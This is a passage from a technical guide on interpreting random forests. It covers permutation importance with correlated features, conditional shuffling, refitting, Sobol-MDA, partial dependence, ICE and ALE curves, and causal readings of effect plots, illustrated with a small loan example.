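| Shuffling among rows with similar other features | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| Dropping the feature and refitting | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 3.8 |

Ordinary shuffling correctly gives $x_1$ four times the score of $x_3$, since the coefficient of $x_1$ is twice as large. The other two procedures put $x_3$ first, also correctly, because losing $x_1$ alone reduces accuracy less than losing $x_3$. Working out the last column from the single scores requires knowing the correlation.

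Bénard and colleagues proved that, in large tables, the per-tree and whole-model versions of permutation importance approach a sum of three terms. For $x_1$ the sum is 0.19 + 1 + 0.81 = 2. The 0.19 is the variance that the model can no longer explain without the feature. The 1 is the variance the feature would account for if it were independent of the others. The 0.81 arises because shuffling shifts the average prediction. This term is zero for independent features and grows with dependence, and Bénard and colleagues find no clear meaning in it. The three terms add up to a simple total in an additive model like this one, but when features interact as well as depend on each other, the sum answers neither question exactly.

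Bladen and colleagues connect the two questions to the usual output of a linear regression. Ordinary shuffling tracks a feature's coefficient, while refitting tracks its t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error. In their framework $\Delta$ runs from 0 for independent features towards 1 for identical ones, and with $\beta$ as the coefficient, the square root of the rise in error after refitting is

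$$\beta\,(1-\Delta)\sqrt{1+c},$$

where $c$ is the share of the lost coefficient that each remaining feature takes over. They inferred the formula for $c$ from simulations instead of deriving it. Forests followed the general trend, but their refitting scores were too low for nearly independent features and too high for strongly dependent ones.

The choice between marginal and conditional importance depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses postcodes needs marginal importance, because a conditional score near zero may only mean that another column identifies the same neighbourhoods. A clinic that wants to stop paying for a redundant blood test needs conditional importance. Bénard and colleagues add that a short list of predictors should include only one of two strongly correlated features, while a list for domain experts should include both, since the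 two may measure different physical quantities.

### Shuffling within similar rows

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional shuffling, which moves a feature's values only among similar rows. Their program does this for each tree and each feature.

1. Measure the tree's error on its out-of-bag rows.
2. Choose the features to hold fixed, for example those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the feature of interest. Collect every threshold at which the tree splits them, and cut the whole table into cells at those thresholds.
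3. Shuffle the feature's values within each cell and measure the error again.
4. Average the rise in error over all trees.

Tree 1 splits on debt only at 6.5, so a conditional shuffle of income swaps values only within two groups, the first containing B, E and G and the second containing A, C, D, F and H. Swaps within the first group never cause an error. In the second group, three of the five incomes are at or below 37.5, so each of the three defaulters is misclassified with probability 2/5 and each of the two repayers with probability 3/5. This gives a score of 2.4/8 = 0.30, slightly below the 0.313 from the unrestricted shuffle.

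In the simulation with twelve features, the strong correlated features now scored about the same as the strong independent ones. The weak and useless correlated features scored lower than before, but still somewhat too high. Strobl and colleagues also used 104 chemical properties to predict whether each of 310 short protein fragments binds to a target. Two properties that ranked 8th and 9th with ordinary shuffling were correlated with influential ones. A third, which ranked 11th and was correlated only with uninfluential ones, moved up to 7th.

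A tree supplies thresholds only for features it splits on, which is a weakness of the method. With the copied income column, Tree 1 never uses the copy, so the program has no cells to keep the two columns consistent, and income keeps its full score in that tree. The grid also becomes too coarse or too sparse when many features must be held fixed. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that wide cells bring extrapolation back. The calculation is slow. Foote and Krizanc (2025), whose reliability test appears below, describe it as effective for up to about 500 rows but impractical for large tables.

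Newer versions replace the grid with a statistical model of the features. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each column's ranks to values on a bell curve. They predict the feature being scored from the others, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale, so every new value stays within the observed range. The method reproduces the true joint distribution if the converted columns have a joint Gaussian distribution. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the correct conditional score is 0.033 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.176 for $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. The estimates nearly matched these values for the linear model and the neural network but varied more for the forest, which had learned the formula less well ($R^2$ of 0.85, against 0.99 for the others).

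The R package *xplainfi* (2026) offers several such feature models, including a tree-based one that handles both numeric and categorical features. It also lets the user choose which features to hold fixed. Holding none fixed gives ordinary permutation importance, and holding all the others fixed gives conditional importance. An auditor could also hold only last year's income fixed to see what this year's income adds.

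Even with a perfect conditional shuffle, the importance scores of two strong features can both fall towards zero, and below that of a much weaker feature, just because the two are correlated (see the table above). Zhu and Apley consider this drawback as serious as extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch accept it and recommend the conditional methods.

### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial column that has the same correlations with the other columns as the original, but adds no information about the outcome once the real columns are known. An ordinary shuffled copy, like the shadows in Boruta, lacks those correlations. Replacing the real feature with its knockoff and measuring the rise in error is another form of conditional shuffling. *xplainfi* also includes conditional predictive impact, a significance test by David Watson and Marvin Wright based on this idea.

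Bénard and colleagues rejected knockoffs because they require the features' conditional distributions, which are hard to estimate from a limited table. In the linear regression on the Boston data, knockoffs made on the bell-curve scale reduced the zoning feature's score from 220 to 54, while shuffling the prediction errors on the same scale reduced it to 0.72. Both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, so at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

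### Dropping a feature and refitting

The most direct way to measure conditional importance is to remove the feature, grow a new forest and record the rise in error on unseen rows. This is often called LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". A variant shuffles the column before regrowing the forest, so that both forests have the same number of features. Neither method requires modeling the features or predicting on impossible rows.

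Hooker and Mentch compared both versions with conditional shuffling and with a method that replaces the feature with conditionally drawn values before refitting. On tables of 200 rows, all four methods ranked the features in the same order apart from random variation, and all gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower scores when the two were correlated. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature looked important by the standard out-of-bag score but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and regrew the forest. Someone who selected features by the standard score might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

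With 60 features and 10,000 rows, the method requires training 60 additional forests, which would take about 100 minutes at the training speed measured on BeyondArena. The larger problem for an audit is that the scores compare two forests, and neither necessarily behaves like the one in use. If one column is an exact copy of another, both also score about zero, because each can replace the other. Deleting every feature with a score near zero would then remove both. Features should be removed one at a time, with the scores recomputed after each removal.

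### Sobol-MDA

Bénard and colleagues designed Sobol-MDA to estimate the result of refitting a forest without a given feature, but with no new trees to grow. To remove the feature from a tree, the program sends every row down both sides of each split on that feature, so a row can end up in several leaves. It then predicts each row's outcome by averaging the outcomes of the training rows that reach exactly the same set of leaves. The feature's importance is the increase in the forest's out-of-bag error when it uses these predictions, divided by the variance of the outcome.

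Without income, Tree 1 can still split the loans at a debt of 6.5. Loans B, E and G, none of which defaulted, reach one set of leaves. Loans A, C, D, F and H, three of which defaulted, reach another. The tree now predicts 0 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. Its average squared error on the eight loans rises from 0 to (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36)/8 = 0.15, before dividing by the variance.

Bénard and colleagues proved that the Sobol-MDA score approaches the correct conditional value as tables get larger, even when features are dependent and interact. In their tests, it selected features better than its competitors. Its computing time does not grow with the number of features, while the time for refitting grows with the square of that number. A small table or shallow trees can still cause errors, because a tree can use only the splits it already has. Tree 1 has no split on the copied income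 column, so Sobol-MDA would still give income a score of 0.15 in that tree, while a refitted tree could use the copy and lose no accuracy. The published program extends ranger and is a research implementation for numerical outcomes.

### Scoring features as a group

Shuffling several columns in the same order preserves the relationships between them. Shuffling the two income columns this way recovered their full score of 0.234. The method takes little compute, uses the existing forest, and measures the marginal importance of the group as a whole. It still breaks the connection between the group and the remaining features, so it only avoids extrapolation if the groups are nearly independent of each other. Hooker and Mentch consider jointly removing or shuffling pairs of features, and then refitting, the most reliable check they know.

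Zhou and colleagues use groups to correct the scores of single features. For each feature, they find the other features correlated with it among rows with the same outcome, remove those other features, and compare forests grown with and without the feature itself. A second version uses a clustering algorithm to divide the features into fixed groups. They tried both versions on seven public data sets. In a data set of wheat kernels, the ordinary score for compactness was almost zero because area and perimeter determine it exactly. The first version raised that score a little. In a data set of liver patients, the first version raised the score of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase from nearly zero, giving it a high rank. The clustering version left the score near zero because it had put the enzyme in a group of its own.

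These results are weak evidence, because Zhou and colleagues judged most of the corrections by whether they agreed with medical or other background knowledge. Age affects the heart, but that does not show that age improves a forest that already has a patient's test results. They also acknowledge that their scores are slightly too high, because the remaining feature gets credit for information from the related features they removed. The excess can be large. In the linear example with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, removing $x_2$ raises the fitted coefficient of $x_1$ to 1.9, so $x_1$ scores 1.9² = 3.61, nearly all of the 3.8 that $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute together. By symmetry, $x_2$ gets the same score.

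### A test for unreliable scores

Because the remedies take time, Foote and Krizanc proposed a way to find out whether they are needed. *TRIP* stands for "Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation". It measures how far a shuffled row lies from the training rows that determine its prediction. If $L_b(x)$ is the set of training rows in the leaf that row $x$ reaches in tree $b$, and $d$ is the distance between two rows, then

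$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_b \sum_{i \in L_b(x)} d(x, x_i)}{\sum_b |L_b(x)|}.$$

The user adds a column of random numbers to the table before growing the forest. The program shuffles a real feature and calculates the distance $D$ for every row, then does the same for the random column, which is independent of everything else in the table. If the distances are clearly larger for the real feature, shuffling it has pushed rows away from the data. To obtain a p-value, the program repeatedly swaps the two distances at random within each row and counts how often the average difference is at least as extreme as the observed one. A low p-value warns the user that the feature's permutation score may be unreliable.

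In simulations with 500 rows and eight features, two of them correlated at 0.75, the correlated features had p-values mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. These have zero correlation but determine each other almost completely, so a correlation table would not show the dependence. When Foote and Krizanc gave six of the eight features strong correlations in blocks of three, ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent features last, while conditional shuffling ranked them first. A weaker correlation of 0.25 produced ambiguous p-values, roughly between 0.3 and 0.75, and hardly changed the scores.

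The test fails when a table has many features and few rows, because all distances then become similar. With 50 to 150 rows, the p-values for correlated features rose steadily as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. For gene data, Foote and Krizanc first condensed 630 genes into seven combined features, but the 34 test rows were too few for a firm result. Distances also depend on units, so a column in euros can outweigh one in years unless the user rescales them. The test requires a forest grown with the extra random column, so an auditor cannot run it on the forest they received. It also detects extrapolation without measuring how wrong the score is.

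### Alternatives to shuffling

Zhu and Apley propose a score for how much the model uses a feature. Their method changes the feature in small steps between neighbouring values and adds up the resulting changes in the prediction along paths that stay close to real rows. The score is the variance of the resulting curves. The method builds on accumulated local effects, which the next section explains. For an additive model, the score equals the variance of the feature's own term, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the linear example would each score 1 and $x_3$ would score 0.25, at any correlation. In their tests, the rankings resembled those of ordinary shuffling when the model extrapolated well, and were closer to the true ranking than shuffling's when it did not.

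Such scores depend heavily on how one combines the steps. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two simpler indices based on the same small changes. One gave values and rankings far from the correct conditional ones and varied with the choice of grid. The other scored $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same as $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which is correct for marginal importance but not for the conditional importance they wanted to measure.

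Fröhlich and colleagues adjust for correlation while the trees are growing. At each node, their program weights the rows to make the candidate feature nearly uncorrelated with the others, much as medical researchers weight patients to make treated and untreated groups comparable. This removes much of the advantage of features that merely stand in for others. However, strong weights make each split depend on a few rows, so users can set a minimum effective sample size. Lowering it improves the feature scores but reduces accuracy. The method suits researchers who want to know which features generate the outcome, although it cannot help an auditor whose forest has already been trained.

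### What to do with an existing forest

An auditor can first measure the dependence by growing a small forest to predict each feature from the others and noting its out-of-bag accuracy. This misses pairs like the sine and cosine, because a given sine occurs equally often with a positive and a negative cosine of the same size, so the forest always predicts about zero. TRIP detected that pair, so in tables with few features an auditor can run it as a second check, on a forest regrown with the random column. If neither check finds a problem, ordinary shuffling is probably reliable. If some features depend on others, the auditor can group them with those others, shuffle each group together, and report the group's score next to its members' scores. Where single features matter, as with a legally protected attribute, conditional shuffling or refitting can show what the feature adds, but a low score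 there is not evidence that the forest ignores it. The most direct way to check whether the forest ignores a feature is to change the feature's value and see whether the predictions change.

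## Plotting how predictions change with a feature

An importance score measures how much a forest relies on a feature but doesn't show the direction or shape of the effect. A forest might lower its predicted default risk steadily as income rises, or all at once at a single threshold, and income could get the same score in both cases. To show the difference in an effect plot, a program changes the feature's value, runs the forest again and draws the new predictions as a curve.

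### Partial dependence

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the most common effect plot, partial dependence, in 2001. The partial dependence of a model $f$ on feature $j$ at the value $v$ is the average prediction when that feature equals $v$ in every row:

$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_{i,-j}),$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the values of all the other features in row $i$. The program works as follows.

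1. Choose a grid of values for the feature.
2. Write the first grid value into the feature's column in every row, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Predict all the rows and average the predictions.
4. Repeat for the other grid values and plot the averages.

If all eight borrowers earned 30, Tree 1 would predict default for the five with debts above 6.5 and Tree 2 for the four with debts above 8.5. The forest that averages these two trees would have a mean prediction of (5/8 + 4/8)/2 = 0.5625. The income curve stays at this value up to 37.5, where Tree 1 stops predicting defaults. Between 37.5 and 42.5 only Tree 2 predicts them, so the curve drops to 0.25, and above 42.5 it is 0.

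*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives a reason to use partial dependence. If the model is a sum of one part that depends on the feature and another that depends on the other features, partial dependence recovers the feature's part up to an additive constant. If the model is a product of two such parts, it recovers the feature's part up to a constant factor. Averaging the predictions for rows where the feature equals $v$ does neither when the features are related.

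### The curves behind the average

A partial dependence curve is the average of $n$ curves, one per row. Alex Goldstein and colleagues proposed plotting these curves separately and called them individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The forest's ICE curves for income take only three shapes.

| Loans | Income up to 37.5 | 37.5 to 42.5 | Above 42.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, F (debt above 8.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
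| H (debt 8) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, E, G (debt up to 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0 |

No borrower follows the average curve. Income decides the prediction completely for four of them and has no effect on three.

Averages can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. Suppose a higher dose of a drug raises the predicted risk from 0.2 to 0.6 for half the patients and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2 for the other half. The partial dependence curve is flat at 0.4, as it would be for a drug with no effect. The dose's permutation importance would still be high, so ICE curves are worth drawing when a feature has a high score but a flat curve. In a milder case, Zhao and Hastie grew a forest to predict the fuel economy of 398 car models, and as acceleration time rose from 15 to 20 seconds, some cars' curves went up while others went down.

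When ICE curves start at different heights, it is hard to see whether they run parallel. Centring them subtracts each curve's value at a reference point, so that they all equal 0 there. In scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the reference point is the left edge of the plot. On the loans, the centred curves for A, C, D and F fall from 0 to −1, H falls to −0.5, and B, E and G stay at 0. If a feature had the same effect on every row, its centred curves would coincide, so any spread comes from interactions, where the feature's effect depends on the values of other features.

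### Two features at once

Partial dependence on two features is the average prediction when both are set to given values in every row. Software usually draws it as a contour map or a coloured grid. The loan table has only two features, so no others remain to average over, and the plot shows the forest's prediction for each pair of values.

| | Debt up to 6.5 | 6.5 to 8.5 | Above 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
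| Income up to 37.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 37.5 to 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Above 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an example from scikit-learn's guide, a boosted model's predictions of bicycle rentals depend mainly on humidity when the temperature is above 20 degrees Celsius, and on both humidity and temperature when it is colder.

With 60 features there are 1,770 pairs, so users need a way to choose which ones to plot. The H-statistic, which Friedman developed with Bogdan Popescu, compares the joint effect of two features with the sum of their separate effects:

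$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[\text{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - \text{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \text{PD}_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i \text{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}.$$

Computing $H^2$ starts with shifting each partial dependence function so that its average over the rows is zero. $H^2$ is 0 if the joint effect of the two features is the sum of their separate effects. For income and debt, the numerator is 0.305 and the denominator is 1.875, so $H^2$ is 0.16, meaning the interaction accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the joint effect. Some packages report the square root, 0.40 here, so a report should state which one it uses.

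The statistic is slow to compute, because a single pair of features needs up to 3 million predictions on 1,000 rows. If two features hardly affect the predictions, the denominator is close to zero and a trivial interaction can score highly. The statistic also relies on partial dependence, so when features depend on each other, it uses predictions for unlikely combinations of values.

A measure that takes less computation uses the ICE curves directly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) takes the variance of the individual effects at each grid value, averages it over the grid and takes the square root. If each loan's income curve is first shifted to average zero over the eight incomes, the average variance is 0.047 and its square root is 0.22. The effect of income on a single borrower typically differs from the average effect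 by about 22 percentage points. This measure combines all of a feature's interactions, so it does not identify the other features involved.

### Effects by region

When one average curve doesn't represent any row well, separate averages over groups of more similar rows may do better. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), a paper on how to manipulate partial dependence plots, mentions grouping similar ICE curves and averaging each group. Methods such as REPID and GADGET find groups automatically. They split the rows by yes/no questions about the other features, much as a tree does, but choose the splits that make the curves within each group as parallel as possible.

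Splitting the loans at a debt of 8.5 removes 87.5% of the variance between the individual curves. Above 8.5, all four borrowers have the same curve, which falls from 1 to 0. Below 8.5, income changes the prediction only for borrower H. This describes how the forest uses income much better than the single average curve does.

*GRANITE* (2026) generalises this approach and lets the user decide which interactions may remain within a region. In one example, it split 2,000 rows at $x_3 = 0$. The model reduced to $-x_1 + 0.7x_1x_4$ on one side and $x_1 + 0.7x_1x_2$ on the other. Each remaining interaction involves only two features, so a user can plot it. A single curve for $x_1$ across all the rows would have mixed slopes of −1 and +1.

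Regions are easiest to defend when there are few of them and the splits make sense to someone who knows the subject. Each split leaves fewer rows for each curve, and a search over many features will sometimes find a split that reflects only noise in the forest.

### Choices that change the picture

By default, scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* uses a grid of 100 equally spaced values between the feature's 5th and 95th percentiles. If the feature has fewer distinct values than that, it uses those values instead. For the loans, it would calculate the curve at the eight incomes and join the points with straight lines, so the plot would show a slope between 35 and 50 where the forest has two sharp steps. When a feature is skewed, as income is, most of an equally spaced grid may lie where there are few people. A grid of quantiles avoids this by putting the same number of rows between neighbouring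 points.

The default grid leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the rows. This hides some of the least reliable parts of the curve, but an auditor who is interested in the people in those rows can set a wider range. A plot should always mark where the data lie. A copy of the source code in Gemfury's *partial dependence* shows that scikit-learn's plotting function puts tick marks at the feature's deciles. Where the marks are far apart, few rows support the curve.

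Forest curves also tend to flatten at both ends, even when the true relationship does not. In the middle of the range, a leaf contains rows on both sides of a given value, so their outcomes roughly balance. At the top edge, all the other rows in the leaf have lower values, so if the outcome rises steadily, the leaf's average is too low. The curve therefore bends towards the horizontal before it becomes constant beyond the last threshold. A reader could mistake this for saturation and conclude, for instance, that extra income stops helping above a certain level. Overlaying the curve of a simple model is a quick check. *Random forest versus logistic regression* overlays the partial dependence curves of a forest and a logistic regression for three simulated tables of 1,000 rows.

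### The shortcut for trees

Running every row through the forest at each grid value is slow, but trees allow a faster approximation. For each grid value, the program walks down each tree once. At a split on the plotted feature, it follows the branch the value belongs to. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went there. The weighted average of the leaf values it reaches is that tree's point on the curve.

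At an income of 30, the program goes left at Tree 1's first split and reaches the debt split, where three of the four training rows went to the default side, so Tree 1 contributes 0.75. Tree 2 splits on debt first and sends half the rows each way, so it contributes 0.5. The forest's value is the average, 0.625, compared with 0.5625 from the full calculation. The difference comes from Tree 1, where the shortcut uses the debts of only the four low earners, while the full calculation uses the debts of all eight borrowers.

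Scikit-learn uses the shortcut by default for regression forests but doesn't offer it for classification forests, so the same data, with outcomes coded 0 and 1, can give different curves depending on the type of forest. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the two methods will likely disagree when features are correlated. In R, gbm and pdp offer the shortcut for boosted trees, as Loecher's *Partial Dependence Trees* describes. An auditor who cannot reproduce a published curve should first check which method was used. The full calculation is better for a report because it matches the definition and also produces the ICE curves, which the shortcut cannot.

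### How certain is the curve?

A smooth feature-effect curve looks more certain than it is. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, divide the curve's error into parts with different remedies. The model may be systematically wrong, and it may change when trained on other data. Averaging over a limited number of rows also adds random error and possibly bias.

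The random error from averaging is the easiest to calculate. For partial dependence, its variance at any grid value is the variance of the ICE curves there, divided by the number of rows. At an income of 30, the standard deviation of the eight ICE values is 0.46. If a large loan table had the same spread, the curve would have a standard error of 0.046 with 100 rows and 0.015 with 1,000, so a few hundred to a thousand rows are usually enough. If a feature has no interactions, its ICE curves are parallel, so averaging adds no random error to the shape of the partial dependence curve.

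Retraining the model usually changes a partial dependence curve more than computing the curve from different rows does. If row F is removed from the loan table, the retrained tree no longer uses income, and its partial dependence on income is flat at 0.43. If row B is removed instead, the curve drops straight from 1 to 0 at 37.5. Heiß and colleagues measured the effect of retraining in simulations with 1,250 rows. For a deliberately overfitted boosted model, the partial dependence curve of one feature had a total variance of 0.086. Only 0.003 of that came from the limited number of rows used for the plot, so using more would hardly have improved the curve.

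To show this uncertainty, a user can grow perhaps 15 forests on random subsets of the rows, draw the curve of each, and add a band based on their spread. The subsets overlap, so the forests are more alike than forests from independent tables, and a band from the usual standard error is too narrow. Christoph Molnar and colleagues therefore adopt a correction that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio devised for comparing learning algorithms. It multiplies the variance between the $m$ curves by

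$$\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}$$

instead of $1/m$, where $n_1$ is the number of rows used to train each forest and $n_2$ the number held out to draw its curve. With 15 forests and an 80/20 split, the band becomes 2.2 times as wide. Such a band describes the training procedure, so an auditor of one particular forest still has to show that forest's own curve. The spread of the ICE curves is something else again, since it shows differences between rows and would remain with unlimited data.

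Heiß and colleagues also tested whether to draw curves from training or held-out rows. Training rows can in theory add bias, but the bias was negligible, even for overfitted models, and having more rows made the curves more accurate. Averaging curves over cross-validation folds did about as well, and clearly better for some overfitted models. They tested boosted trees and additive models but not forests. Even so, memorised outcomes distort effect curves drawn from training rows less than they distort permutation importance, because effect curves don't compare predictions with outcomes.

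### Accumulated local effects

When features depend on each other, partial dependence extrapolates, as shuffling does, for example to a borrower with an income of 70 and a debt of 15. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), an alternative that changes each row's value only slightly.

The program first cuts the feature's range into $K$ bins with edges $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$, usually at quantiles. For each row in a bin, it predicts twice, once with the feature at the bin's upper edge and once at its lower edge, and takes the difference. It averages the differences within each bin and adds up the averages from left to right:

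$$\text{ALE}_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{bin } k} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big] - c.$$

Here $k(v)$ is the bin that contains $v$, $n_k$ is the number of rows in bin $k$, and the constant $c$ shifts the curve so its average over the rows is zero. Only the changes along the curve are meaningful, not its height.

With cut points at 20, 45 and 70, the first income bin contains loans A to E. Raising their income from 20 to 45 lowers the forest's prediction from 1 to 0 for A, C and D and leaves it unchanged for B and E, so the average change is −3/5 = −0.6. Partial dependence falls by 0.5625 over the same range because it also averages over F, G and H, whose incomes are far higher. Those three loans make up the second bin, where the prediction is 0 at both edges, so the curve stays level.

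The choice of bins affects the result. With four bins of two loans each, the cut points are 20, 25, 35, 50 and 70, and predictions change only in the bin containing E and F. E's prediction stays at 0 and F's falls from 1 to 0, so the total drop is 0.5 instead of 0.6. *Disentangled Attribution Curves for Interpreting Random Forests and Boosted Trees* (2019) criticises ALE for this sensitivity and proposes a curve that uses the forest's internal structure instead. Wide bins bring back extrapolation, which is why Borgonovo and colleagues include ALE among the methods that extrapolation can affect, though the new points stay within one bin's width of real rows. Narrow bins contain few rows and make the curve noisy. RHALE, a variant of ALE, chooses the bins automatically to balance these two problems.

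ALE curves can be very noisy in small tables. In one simulation by Heiß and colleagues, with about 100 bins and an overfitted boosted model, the variance of the ALE curve was 0.10 when they computed it on 1,250 training rows and 0.53 when they used 250 held-out rows, which left only two to three rows per bin. Using the training rows is therefore especially helpful for ALE. The R package ale, described in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023), adds bootstrap confidence intervals to the curves.

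ALE needs two predictions per row, whatever the number of bins. Partial dependence with 50 grid values needs 50, which is 25 times as many. For 10,000 rows, at the prediction speed measured on BeyondArena, a default forest would take about 6 minutes for partial dependence and 14 seconds for ALE. For a pair of features, partial dependence needs 625 times as many predictions as ALE. ALE is harder to use with categories that have no natural order, such as occupations, because it adds up changes from one value to the next.

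### Which curve to trust when features depend on each other

Apley tested partial dependence and ALE on 200 rows in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ were nearly equal and the outcome was exactly $x_1 + x_2^2$. A regression tree with 100 leaves fitted the data well. Its ALE curves were close to the true line and the true parabola, but its partial dependence on $x_1$ was much too high at small values of $x_1$, because the method extrapolated to rows that paired a small $x_1$ with a large $x_2$. Apley repeated the comparison with neural networks on 50 new tables. The ALE curves were accurate every time, but the partial dependence curves were often useless.

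Simply averaging the predictions for rows with similar values of $x_1$ also avoids extrapolation, but it mixes up the two effects. Rows with a high $x_1$ have a high $x_2$ as well, so the average rises for both reasons. ALE avoids this by comparing each row with itself. In the formula above, the difference for one row is

$$(z_k + x_2^2) - (z_{k-1} + x_2^2) = z_k - z_{k-1},$$

so the contribution of $x_2$ cancels.

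Many practitioners conclude that ALE should replace partial dependence. The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* states that a partial dependence plot "cannot be trusted" when features are correlated. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, disagrees, because the two curves have different targets. Grömping's example is the model

$$y = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2,$$

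with a mean of 10 and a variance of 4 for $x_1$, and a mean of 50 and a variance of 25 for $x_2$. Partial dependence on $x_2$ is a straight line with a slope of 0.5 at any correlation. The slope of the ALE curve depends on the correlation, even though the model is the same.

| Slope of the curve at | $x_2 = 40$ | $x_2 = 50$ | $x_2 = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, any correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
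| ALE, correlation −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| ALE, correlation 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ALE, correlation 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The ALE curve bends when the data change, even though the model stays the same, because ALE describes the effect of small changes on the rows that exist. Partial dependence instead averages the effect over the whole population. In this model, the effect of a small change in $x_2$ is $-0.5 + 0.1x_1$ per unit. When the correlation is −0.9, rows with an $x_2$ of 40 have an $x_1$ of 13.6 on average, so the effect for them averages 0.86.

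Apley gives a similar example of an interaction. If the model is $x_1x_2$ and both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, partial dependence on $x_1$ is zero everywhere and the ALE curve is the parabola $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)/2$. (The 2016 text omits the division by 2.) Apley considers the debate over which curve is better largely academic, because neither should be read alone when the interaction is this strong.

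Grömping's defence applies fully only to models that extrapolate well, such as a correctly specified linear regression. A forest extrapolates poorly, so its partial dependence curve can be far from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Grömping therefore proposes a stratified version, which draws separate curves for groups of rows with similar values of a second feature. This can reduce the distortion when the two features are strongly correlated.

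For a forest with dependent features, accumulated local effects (ALE) is a safer default than partial dependence, because its errors are mostly noise that more rows can reduce. Drawing both curves takes little extra effort, and the choice between them matters only if they disagree. The cause is then either extrapolation or an interaction between dependent features, and a two-feature plot or curves for separate groups can usually show which.

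### When a curve describes cause and effect

Partial dependence shows how the forest's predictions change with income. It does not show whether a borrower who earned more would be less likely to default. Zhao and Hastie repeat a well-known warning from a study of pneumonia patients. A model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk would have put these patients in danger.

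Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for partial dependence is identical to Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard formula for estimating causal effects from observational data:

$$E[Y \mid \text{do}(X_j = v)] = \int E[Y \mid X_j = v, X_{-j} = x]\, dP(x).$$

The left side is the average outcome if someone set the feature to $v$ for everyone. The right side is the partial dependence of a model that predicts the average outcome perfectly. The two are equal under these conditions:

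- No other feature in the model is an effect of the plotted feature.
- The other features block every back-door path, meaning every route by which a common cause could link the plotted feature to the outcome.

Zhao and Hastie add that the model must predict well, and that the conditions require knowledge of the subject, which no plot can supply. Zhao's talk on ALE, *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* (2024), also lists overlap, which means that every value of the plotted feature must be possible with every combination of the other features. Lack of overlap is the causal counterpart of extrapolation.

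The loan forest probably fails both of the main conditions. Debt is partly an effect of income. Illness can reduce income and cause defaults, but the table has no column for it. Adding columns doesn't always help, because including a feature that is an effect of two others can create a misleading link between them.

When the plotted feature affects other features, a partial dependence curve leaves out any influence that passes through them. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence shows what it calls natural direct effects, in which the other features keep the values they had before the change. It also defines a total dependence plot, which lets the other features respond to the change but requires a causal model of how the features influence one another. According to Zhao, ALE can also be interpreted causally, as an accumulation of direct effects. Unlike partial dependence,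 this interpretation also requires that nothing else influences both the plotted feature and the features it affects.

Zhao and Hastie applied these ideas to a random forest that predicts house prices in 506 Boston suburbs, to find out whether air pollution lowers prices. They assumed that pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime or distance from the centre, and that these features account for all common causes of pollution and price. The forest's partial dependence curve was almost flat until the concentration of nitric oxides reached about 0.67 in the data's units, then dropped sharply, whereas the economists who collected the data had assumed that a home's value changes smoothly with air quality. The ICE curves had nearly the same shape, so the effect hardly depended on the other features. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal or came from a common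 cause missing from the data.

In the raw data, houses further from the city's employment centres were more expensive. In the forest's ICE curves, price fell with distance, but substantially only for houses very close to the centre. Location influences crime and other features in the model, so the curves show only its direct effect, that is, buyers pay more for the closer of two otherwise similar districts. The total effect is that prices rise with distance, probably because inner districts have more crime. An adviser who mistook the curves for the total effect would get its direction wrong.

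## Explaining a single prediction

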